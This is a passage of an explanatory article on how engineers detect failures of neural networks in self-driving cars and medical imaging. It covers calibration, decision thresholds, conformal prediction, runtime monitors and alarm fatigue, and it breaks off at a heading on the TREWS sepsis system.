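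Some developers now want to use models that answer questions about a road scene in words. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five that are small enough to be considered for use in cars. Their calibration errors on two sets of driving questions ranged from about 11 to 63 percent. Glare cut one model's accuracy from 42 to 30 percent while its calibration error rose from 50 to 63 percent, so its confidence scores hardly reflected the loss. Another model, DriveFusionQA, had one of the lower calibration errors, at 13.5 percent on clean images, but a measure of its uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so an operator couldn't use it to decide whether to believe a particular answer.

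### A threshold of one in a thousand

Suppose that a car's software puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead at p. Braking for nothing has a cost F, for the false action, and failing to brake for a real pedestrian has a cost M, for the miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

- **Brake:** (1 − p) × F
- **Drive on:** p × M

Braking is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranging gives the rule:

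brake if p is greater than F ÷ (F + M)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Charles Elkan set out a rule for choosing the probability above which a system should act, based on how bad each kind of error is. If failing to brake for a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001. The car should brake even if it is 99.8 percent likely that nobody is there, because the remaining 0.2 percent chance is above the threshold.

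So the decision depends on whether a score near zero should be 0.0005 or 0.002, not on whether a higher score is 0.66 or 0.86. Suppose 10,000 scenes each have a score of 0.0005, which is below the threshold for braking. If the scores are right, five of the scenes contain a pedestrian. With a loss of 1,000 for each missed pedestrian and 1 for each time the car brakes needlessly, driving on gives a total loss of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000, and braking every time gives 9,995. But if the true share is 0.002, there are 20 pedestrians, and driving on gives a loss of 20,000, compared with 9,980 for braking. An error of only 0.0015 in the scores, about a tenth of the calibration error that Mahin and colleagues measured for the YOLO detectors, therefore makes the loss about twice what it would be if the car braked every time.

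Tests rarely reveal errors of this size. In 1,000 scenes, engineers would expect zero or one pedestrian under one possibility and about two under the other, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. They would need many thousands of scenes, and as many again for fog and for night. *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets* (2021) describes the same shortage in language processing, where rare categories have too few samples to measure calibration. *Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks* (2018) found that probabilities above 0.1 from two image networks generally matched the outcomes, but very small ones needed correction. It also points out that the usual calibration error mainly reflects the high probabilities. Grouping predictions into logarithmic bins, such as 0.0001 to 0.001 and 0.001 to 0.01, is a better check, which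 *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2025) recommends for wireless networks that must almost never fail.

The right threshold also depends on the situation. If a lorry is close behind on a motorway, a false stop may do 100 times as much harm, which raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.09. Even when the harms stay the same, a threshold chosen on one kind of data can fail on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a signal for when a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On an outside set of videos, the original threshold gave the right decision 14 percent of the time, while a threshold chosen for those videos did so 87 percent of the time. The signal was still useful with a new threshold, but finding that threshold required labelled examples, which a car driving into its first snowstorm doesn't have.

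According to the documentation for the programming library scikit-learn, developers can set the threshold directly from how bad each kind of error is if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. None of these requirements holds for rare failures in unfamiliar conditions.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose that the scores were perfect. An operator would still have to work out what lay behind a low one. These invented cases could all produce a score of 0.4:

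| Cause | What still works | What the operator should do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a car's front camera | Radar and the other cameras | Slow down, stop and clean it | Perhaps a minute |
| A person half hidden by a parked van | Everything | Brake | A second or two |
| A blurred chest X-ray | The software, on a sharp image | Repeat the X-ray | Minutes to hours |
| A new scanner unlike those in the training data | The scanner, but not the software | Read all of that day's images without the software | Before the next report |

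The code 1202 also left out most of this. Bales could act on the alarm because he had the rest from notes, rehearsals and other instruments. It is difficult to prepare in the same way for a score of 0.4 because the score does not correspond to any one condition.

A confidence score also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it reflects. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the input itself from uncertainty that more training data would reduce. If a shadow on an X-ray is so faint that experienced radiologists disagree about it, the patient needs another test, but if the shadow is obvious to any radiologist and merely rare in the training data, the doctor should overrule the software. Hendrycks and colleagues note that organisations with a good record of running hazardous systems, such as nuclear power plants, need possible explanations of how an anomaly arose as well as a warning.

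### Sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any network, however badly calibrated. To get a 90 percent guarantee, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each, they calculate 1 minus the score of the right answer, which is large when the network did badly.
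2. They sort the 99 results and note the 90th smallest. Suppose that it is 0.80.
3. For a new input, the software lists every answer for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.80, which means every answer with a score of at least 0.20.

In the softmax example, pedestrian (0.66) and bicycle (0.24) make the list and other (0.10) does not.

To prove this, we add the new input to the 99 examples. If the input comes from the same source as they do, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The result therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the right answer.

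A conformal set's guarantee depends on an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the new input and the examples could have come in any order. Examples from clear days are not exchangeable with a foggy night, so the guarantee stops holding without warning. Simpler thresholds have the same limitation. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that two studies of object detectors set their thresholds on data from the training conditions, so neither can guarantee a rate of misses when the weather changes. Before relying on a conformal set, a car needs a separate monitor to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

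The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If a tenth of a car's driving is at night, the lists could be right 95 percent of the time by day and 45 percent at night and still reach 90 percent overall. Engineers can calculate separate guarantees for day and night if they have enough examples of each.

A list of possible labels can be easier to act on than a confidence score. If a car's network outputs "pedestrian or bicycle", the car should brake in either case. "Tumour or healthy tissue" doesn't help a radiologist decide between the two, although it does mark the scan as one to read with care.

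### The case for probabilities

There is also a serious argument for using confidence scores. A sensible choice between braking and driving on weighs how likely each outcome is against how bad it would be, and a calibrated probability supplies the likelihoods. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) makes this point with a table of costs like the one above. An alarm that only sounds or stays silent loses some of this information. Guo and colleagues proposed that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence, and that a diagnostic system with low confidence should hand over to a doctor. Hendrycks and colleagues see calibration as a way to help people judge when to override a system.

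Automatic planning software can use probabilities well. It can recalculate its threshold for acting many times a second as the consequences of an error change, and slow down slightly at a probability of 0.001 while it waits for the next image. There is also evidence that a network's uncertainty can predict failures. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), simulated cars failed in 1 percent of the least uncertain tenth of cases and 15 percent of the most uncertain tenth. A simple formula converted the uncertainty into failure probabilities with a calibration error of 0.014. The test used new maps but the same simulator, so real fog or a dirty lens could still make the formula less accurate.

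Weather forecasting is the best-known example of useful confidence scores. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and they have had decades of this feedback. Ovadia and colleagues grade neural networks with the Brier score, which a meteorological journal published in 1950. People who hear the forecast have hours to decide whether to take an umbrella, a decision they have made hundreds of times. In medicine, a physician with a sepsis estimate may also have hours to decide, and a radiology department can use scores to choose which scans to read first. A well-calibrated score is useful to them, although *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that medical image classifiers remain overconfident even after correction.

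A driver has neither the time nor the practice to act on a confidence score. Bales estimated that his own decision took 10 to 18 seconds, even with the response already agreed, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 280 to 500 metres in that time. The driver would also have to know that the number to watch for is 0.001 on an empty road and 0.09 with a lorry behind. Guo and colleagues argue that people have a natural intuition for probabilities, but the 1996 psychology paper they cite tested this with written problems, not in traffic. This objection to showing drivers a probability is based on arithmetic, not an experiment, but practice seems unlikely to solve the problem, because most drivers will meet very few real failures.

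It makes more sense for engineers to decide beforehand at what probability the car should brake or call for a response. The operator then gets an instruction, but it is only as good as the tiny probabilities behind it. Software can also combine successive scores, which matters because they may be unstable. In one test in rain at night, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that confidence rose as the car approached the hazard, then dropped, then recovered. A driver who glanced at the display during the drop would have had less reason to brake than a moment earlier, even though the car was closer.

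## How can a system notice that its network is failing?

Confidence scores come from the same network whose failures they are supposed to reveal. Engineers can add a separate monitor to check the output. Some monitors reuse numbers from inside the network, and others use a second network, physical rules or a model that describes the scene in words. They differ in how many failures they catch and in how much detail about a failure they could give an operator.

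### Conditions, inputs and errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they detect. Its example is software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

An operating-conditions monitor compares the situation with limits engineers set in advance. For the runway software, the aircraft must be within three nautical miles of the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side, both of which position and attitude sensors can check. An input monitor compares the picture with the training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each picture, including its brightness and the amount of edges, and reject the picture if any of them is far outside the usual range. An error monitor checks the network's internal numbers or its output for signs of a mistake.

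The operating-conditions monitor can show the operator which limit the aircraft has broken, much as code 1202 indicated a specific condition. But it covers only conditions that someone thought of and that a sensor can measure. When the researchers added fog, blur and noise to their test pictures, the position data stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect the change. The input monitor could report that a picture is unusually bright or has few edges, which might point to glare or fog.

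### How researchers score a monitor

Most monitors produce a number, such as a score for how unfamiliar a picture is, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor catches against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

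Suppose three unfamiliar pictures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These form 12 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar picture. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92.

A real monitor has to use one threshold, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) defines it as the share of familiar images that a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones. In the small example, a monitor with a threshold low enough to catch all three unfamiliar pictures also flags one of the four familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 25 percent.

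A detector can get a high AUROC by learning a different distinction from the one intended. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to separate pictures of damaged roads from pictures of clean ones and got an AUROC of about 1. The two sets of pictures came from different cameras and places, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned those differences.

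### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest score is 1 minus the network's highest softmax score. For the earlier output "pedestrian, 0.66", it is 0.34. Software that labels every pixel of a street picture can calculate this score for each pixel, which gives a map of where the network's confidence is low. This method, called maximum softmax, fails whenever the network is overconfident.

The energy score uses the raw numbers z from before the softmax step:

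energy = −log(sum of e^z over all answers)

Unlike the softmax scores, energy depends on the size of the raw numbers. Adding 5 to each of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 leaves the softmax scores unchanged but lowers the energy from −2.42 to −7.42. Familiar inputs tend to produce large raw numbers and therefore low energy, so the monitor treats higher energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

A third method measures distance in feature space. The features are the numbers that the network has computed just before its last layer. The monitor stores the average features of each class in the training data, and how much they vary, then calculates how far a new input is from the nearest class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

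distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the features of the new input, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features both average 10 for pedestrians, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input with features 13 and 10 is at a distance of 3, because its first feature is three standard deviations from the average. An input with features 10 and 15 is at a distance of only 1, because a difference of 5 in the second feature is one standard deviation.

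None of these scores identifies a cause, though a pixel map can show the operator where the strange object is, and a distance monitor could display the most similar training images. A radiologist learns little more from a single energy value for a whole X-ray than from a low confidence score.

### Results on roads

Fishyscapes is a widely used test with street pictures that contain objects missing from the training data. Its Static part has objects pasted into the pictures, and its Lost & Found part has real, mostly small obstacles on the road. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares its own detector with older methods:

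| Method | Static: AUROC | Static: false alarms at 95% detection | Lost & Found: AUROC | Lost & Found: false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017) | 0.931 | 23.3% | 0.908 | 10.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 0.968 | 11.7% | 0.968 | 11.2% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 0.998 | 0.27% | 0.994 | 0.06% |

OoDDINO chains several large models together. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) say this makes such detectors too slow for a car. Their own detector, LARAD, is a single network. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04 percent on the Static collection, and 0.991 and 4.0 percent on RoadAnomaly.

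No detector is best on every test. LARAD's false-alarm rate on Lost & Found was 11.6 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for PixOOD, another recent detector. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on an object's surroundings and is less sensitive to tiny, isolated obstacles. LARAD did better on the anomaly part of a third test, SegmentMeIfYouCan, with a rate of 2.5 percent against PixOOD's 54 percent. A manufacturer that chose a detector by one of these tests could badly misjudge its performance on the other.

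These rates are also measured per pixel, so we can't tell from them how often a driver would hear a false alarm. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, the size LARAD uses, a rate of 4.0 percent means that about 40,000 harmless pixels are above the threshold. Those pixels could all belong to one shadow or be scattered over the whole road.

Many detectors learn to find odd textures because their developers created training examples by pasting foreign objects into street scenes. Mu and colleagues point out that such detectors miss ordinary objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone looks the same in the middle of the lane, where it is dangerous, as it does at the roadside, where it is harmless. Mu's team therefore made more than 6,000 training pictures by moving objects from the background onto the road.

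### Results in hospitals

Medical images are harder. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 methods on three tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue samples, identifying instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The unfamiliar images were similar enough to the training data to be plausible in practice, such as tissue from another type of cancer or brain scans of stroke patients. These are some of the AUROC values:

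| Method | Tissue samples | Surgical videos | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Maximum softmax and energy did little better than guessing, and energy did worse on surgical videos. One reason is that the network's confidence scores were higher on some unfamiliar images. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average score was 79 percent in familiar videos and 94 percent in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments. The network seems to have used this label for any instrument that fitted no other class.

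Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the excellent results in the last row may be misleading. This method combines distances from many layers of the network, and the researchers weighted the layers using unfamiliar examples, which a hospital may not have. The early layers mainly reflect colours and edges, so the method is good at detecting a different scanner or staining procedure. It did much worse on tissue that contained a different kind of cell but came from the same scanner and laboratory. That weakness could matter more than the high average when a patient has a rare disease and the hospital uses its usual scanner.

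### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

All these tests measure whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs, but an operator needs to know whether the output is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The network correctly labelled a strongly brightened photograph of a cat, although its overall accuracy on pictures brightened that much fell from 94 to 38 percent. It misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same collection as the training pictures.

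In the field, too, a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Smoke may drift through a corner of a surgical video but leave the instrument in plain view, so the network may well label the image correctly even though it is unfamiliar. On the road, the detector YOLO11m missed many pedestrians even in clear daytime scenes like those it had trained on.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They could simulate one because they knew where each picture came from. Across 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures and two networks, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It also rejected many correct outputs on pictures that were only brighter or blurrier than usual. The researchers recommend testing directly whether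 monitors catch errors. This is feasible because researchers already have the right answers for their test pictures, but the driving and medical results above do not include such a test.

### Disagreement and learned failure predictors

The networks in an ensemble can also serve as a monitor, because if they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Suppose five networks each assign a score of 0.6 to "pedestrian". The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is zero. If their scores are instead 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is still 0.6, but the standard deviation is 0.37.

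Scores from five networks could help an operator see why the system is unsure, which a single score cannot do. Five scores of 0.6 suggest an ambiguous picture, while widely differing scores suggest a gap in the training data. But five networks need about five times the computing power of one, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. A less demanding method, called dropout, approximates this by running one network several times while randomly switching off parts of it. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, dropout had an average AUROC of 0.53, the same as maximum softmax.

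Engineers can also train a second network to predict the first one's errors. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for PilotNet, a network that computes a steering angle from a camera image:

1. They trained a deliberately weak version of PilotNet, because a very accurate one would have made too few errors to learn from.
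2. For each image, they produced a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the steering angle.
3. They calculated the difference between PilotNet's angle and the correct one.
4. They trained a second network to predict this difference from the saliency map alone.

The system would alert the driver if the predicted error was more than five degrees. On gentle curves, with steering angles up to 30 degrees, it caught 42 percent of such errors, while a predictor that used the camera image caught 18 percent. Between 30 and 60 degrees, the figures were 56 and 51 percent, and on the sharpest turns both caught 68 percent. So the saliency maps helped mainly on gentle curves, and even there the predictor missed more than half of the failures. These figures are hard to judge because the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and a predictor that always raised an alarm would catch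 every failure.

A learned predictor can estimate how large the network's error is. A warning that the steering is probably off by eight degrees is more informative than a score for how unfamiliar the input is, although a driver would still have to look at the road to know what to do. The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, and it may do badly on kinds of failure missing from those examples.

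### Checks against rules and physics

A system can notice some failures by checking the network's outputs, because some are impossible or implausible whatever the input. For example, a pedestrian cannot move 20 metres in a tenth of a second, and a lorry does not turn into a bicycle. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that check the size and position of detected objects and flag objects that change label or suddenly vanish.

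Such a check might have caught the classification failure before the Uber crash in Tempe. According to the timeline in Bloomfield and Rushby, the software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact, as "other" at 5.2 seconds and as a vehicle again at 4.2 seconds. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the label kept alternating, and then it became "bicycle". A rule that flags changing labels could have raised an alarm more than four seconds before the impact. Nobody knows how often the rule would also have raised alarms for harmless objects, whose labels may have changed too.

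Other rules apply to the car's planned action. Bloomfield and Rushby mention REDriver, a program that compares a self-driving car's planned path with Chinese traffic law. They also suggest checking lesser rules, such as staying at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often breaks this rule, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet often breaks it, the design is probably at fault.

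These monitors can give the operator the most precise message of any type, because each rule has a plain meaning, such as "object ahead changed from vehicle to bicycle" or "planned path crosses a solid line". They are also quick to compute. But a wrong output may break no rule. In surgical navigation, a check could catch a marker that jumps two centimetres between one image and the next, but not one that is always five millimetres from the real tip and moves smoothly with it.

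### Asking a model whether the scene is normal

Most of these monitors can miss the error when a network treats a stop sign on a billboard as a real one, because the sign is a familiar object and its label is correct. To detect this error, a monitor has to take context into account. Researchers have tried using vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, showed real road scenes to more than 30 models and asked, "Is this traffic scene anomalous? Yes or No." Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, answering correctly 85 percent of the time, but it missed 30 percent of the abnormal scenes and took 25 seconds per picture. The researchers then had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before it answered. With this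 method, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 90 percent of the abnormal scenes, up from 62 percent, and took about 18 seconds per picture.

They used this slow procedure to label thousands of pictures, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a much smaller model on the results. On 1,020 test pictures, half of them abnormal, the small model caught 90.8 percent of the abnormal scenes and classified 93.8 percent of all the pictures correctly. It took only 0.08 seconds per picture because it output only whether the scene was normal or abnormal. A version that also described the scene took 14 seconds and was right 84 percent of the time, though the description would be the most useful part for an operator.

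Runwal and colleagues made a similar trade-off. Their monitor runs beside the car's main software and triggers a fail-safe system when it detects something abnormal. It takes about half a second to check five seconds of video and outputs a single word. On clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, it caught 77 percent of the hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal samples. When the researchers compressed the model further to save memory, it caught only 11 percent of the hazards on video, although the same compression had worked comparatively well on still pictures. A monitor can therefore fail silently too, so engineers need to test the exact version they will deploy.

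*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that assesses the car's response, since a car can respond correctly even to a strange scene. A vision-language model receives 2.5 seconds of video from before the decisive moment and selects an action for the car: continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares that action with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77 percent of the wrong responses and raised a false alarm for 12 percent of the correct ones.

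In one clip, a car stops on a motorway because of a stop sign on a billboard. The model generated an explanation that the sign was only a picture and the car should have kept its speed, so stopping was a mismatch. This covers what happened, why it was wrong and what the car should have done, which is more than any other monitor here provides. However, one variant of the system had a typical delay of 47 seconds, which is far too long to help a driver, though an engineer could still use the explanation to investigate the incident afterwards. The same variant detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are more dangerous.

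Some new driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so a monitor can also check whether the path matches the reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that do this. When given information about the lanes, they reached F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.82. (F1 combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Such a monitor could report that the text describes staying in lane while the path leaves it. It raises no alarm if the reasoning and the path rest on the same mistake, because the two still match.

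### Handing control to a simpler system

A monitor can also act without waiting for an operator. In this arrangement, the neural network normally controls the vehicle, and the backup is a much simpler controller that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The monitor checks each of the network's actions and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a permitted area. Suppose it is flying towards the boundary at 10 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is:

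speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 100 ÷ 4 = 25 metres

The monitor must therefore take control at least 25 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for delays. It needs only the drone's position and speed, which conventional navigation equipment supplies. The drone stays inside the boundary whatever the network does, and the operator can learn exactly why the monitor took control.

A car is harder to protect because the danger comes from other road users, and software usually needs a neural network to detect them. If the monitor relies on the same list of objects as the planning software, it can't detect that the network has missed a pedestrian. It approves the planned path as clear and never switches to the simple controller, even if that controller is flawless.

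A monitor with its own sensors and its own perception software reduces this problem. It can also do a simpler job than the main software by treating every object as unknown and keeping a wide margin around it. But the two systems may still fail together. Suppose the network and the monitor each fail in one situation out of 10,000. If these failures were independent, both would fail in one situation out of 100 million. But if fog or an odd posture makes a pedestrian hard for both to detect, so that the monitor misses a tenth of the network's failures, both will fail in one situation out of 100,000, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible amount of testing can establish that the failures are independent.

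A cruder monitor is also more likely to intervene when it doesn't need to. In another of their examples, the main software correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They propose a layer between the two that would change lanes early, so the emergency system rarely has to act. Nuclear power stations use a similar sequence, in which a second system tries to keep the plant within safe limits before a third shuts it down.

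Software that reads scans has no simpler controller to switch to, so its fallback is to withhold the output and refer the image to a clinician, who reads it without the software's help. This is usually safe if there is time, but it depends on a monitor that flags the right images. Even the best method in Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison was unreliable at flagging images that showed an unusual disease but came from a familiar scanner.

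## Why do people ignore alarms from accurate detectors?

When failures are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it separates failures from correct outputs almost perfectly. People who receive these alarms learn that most are false, and many stop responding. The best evidence comes from hospitals, which have for years used software to warn staff about sepsis.

### One true alarm in a hundred

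The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on how often failures occur (the base rate), the share of failures that the monitor catches (the detection rate, or sensitivity) and the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

positive predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

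The top line is the share of all decisions that lead to a true alarm, and the bottom line is the share that lead to any alarm.

Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 decisions, and its monitor catches 99 percent of the failures but also flags 1 percent of the correct outputs. In a million decisions, the 100 failures produce 99 true alarms, and the 999,900 correct outputs produce 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is true.

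The same monitor does much better where failures are common:

| Base rate of failures | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Improving a network makes its alarms less believable. If engineers cut its failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and keep the same monitor, the monitor raises about as many false alarms as before but only a tenth as many true ones.

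Catching more failures barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. To make half of the alarms true, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. In a car whose network made ten decisions a second, the original monitor would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, though, because successive camera images are similar.

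### Where to put the threshold

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off with two bell curves, one for the monitor's scores on correct outputs and another, further to the right, for its scores on failures. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the monitor can distinguish failures from correct outputs, and moving the threshold does not change it.

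If both curves have the same width, the monitor in the example has a d′ of 4.65. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9995, better than nearly all the detectors in published tests. Here is what it does with a million decisions, 100 of them failures, at three thresholds:

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average correct output) | Failures caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
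| 2.33 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 3.09 | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3.72 | 82 | 100 | 45% |

Going from the first row to the last removes 99 percent of the false alarms but misses 17 more failures. The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is. False alarms change the behaviour of the person who hears them. Designers who overlook this often prefer a low threshold, since a missed failure can kill someone and a false alarm looks harmless.

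### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists distinguish between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is relaxing or doing other work while it is silent. In the example, the monitor misses only one failure in the 989,902 decisions on which it stays silent, but almost all of its alarms are false. A sensible operator would therefore rely on it fully but be reluctant to act when it sounds.

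An influential theory holds that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials, each 30 seconds long. One group had no help, and a second had an aid that announced every such event correctly. Two more groups had aids that were right in only 48 trials. One aid announced all 40 events but added 32 false alarms, while the other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 events.

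Students whose aid gave false alarms detected events less well (d′ of 2.04) than students whose aid missed events (2.61) or students with no aid (3.03). They accepted 93 percent of the true alarms, compared with 100 percent in the group whose aid never gave a false one. They also mistook 35 percent of the false alarms for real ones.

Dixon and colleagues measured performance on the joystick task only before any alarm or event, when the aid was silent. The students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their aid never missed anything. So false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. In an earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying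 simulated drones and found that their attention similarly shifted towards the gauges when the aid was prone to false alarms.

These experiments were less demanding than real monitoring. In the false-alarm group, 40 of 72 alarms were true, a positive predictive value of 56 percent, and the students still answered nearly all of the true ones. The experiment did not test how they would respond over months of looking after patients if only one alarm in a hundred were true. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes the opposite problem, apparent over-reliance on automation, as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

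### The Epic Sepsis Model

People who receive too many alarms become less responsive to them, which is called alarm fatigue. Researchers can measure it by how many alarms staff answer and how quickly. Sepsis detection software is a good case study because sepsis is fairly rare, treatment is urgent, and hospital records show afterwards which patients had it.

The most widely used sepsis program in the US, the Epic Sepsis Model, gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Its maker, Epic, is a medical-records company that had 42 percent of the US acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. The first version, from 2018, used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method than a neural network, but Bayes' rule applies to its alarms in the same way.

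*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so its positive predictive value was 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12 percent. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

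The alerts added even less than that, since doctors had often already begun treatment. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

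The alerts could also come too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the median alert in two Houston emergency departments arrived just as the patient met the definition of sepsis.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Mirugwe attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. If staff in Michigan had responded to the same share of alerts, and to true and false alerts equally often, they would have responded to 13 percent of the 33 percent of sepsis cases the model caught, or about 4 percent of all sepsis cases. Ignoring most alerts saves time, but staff who don't look at an alert can't tell whether it is true.

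### How clinicians responded to TREWS

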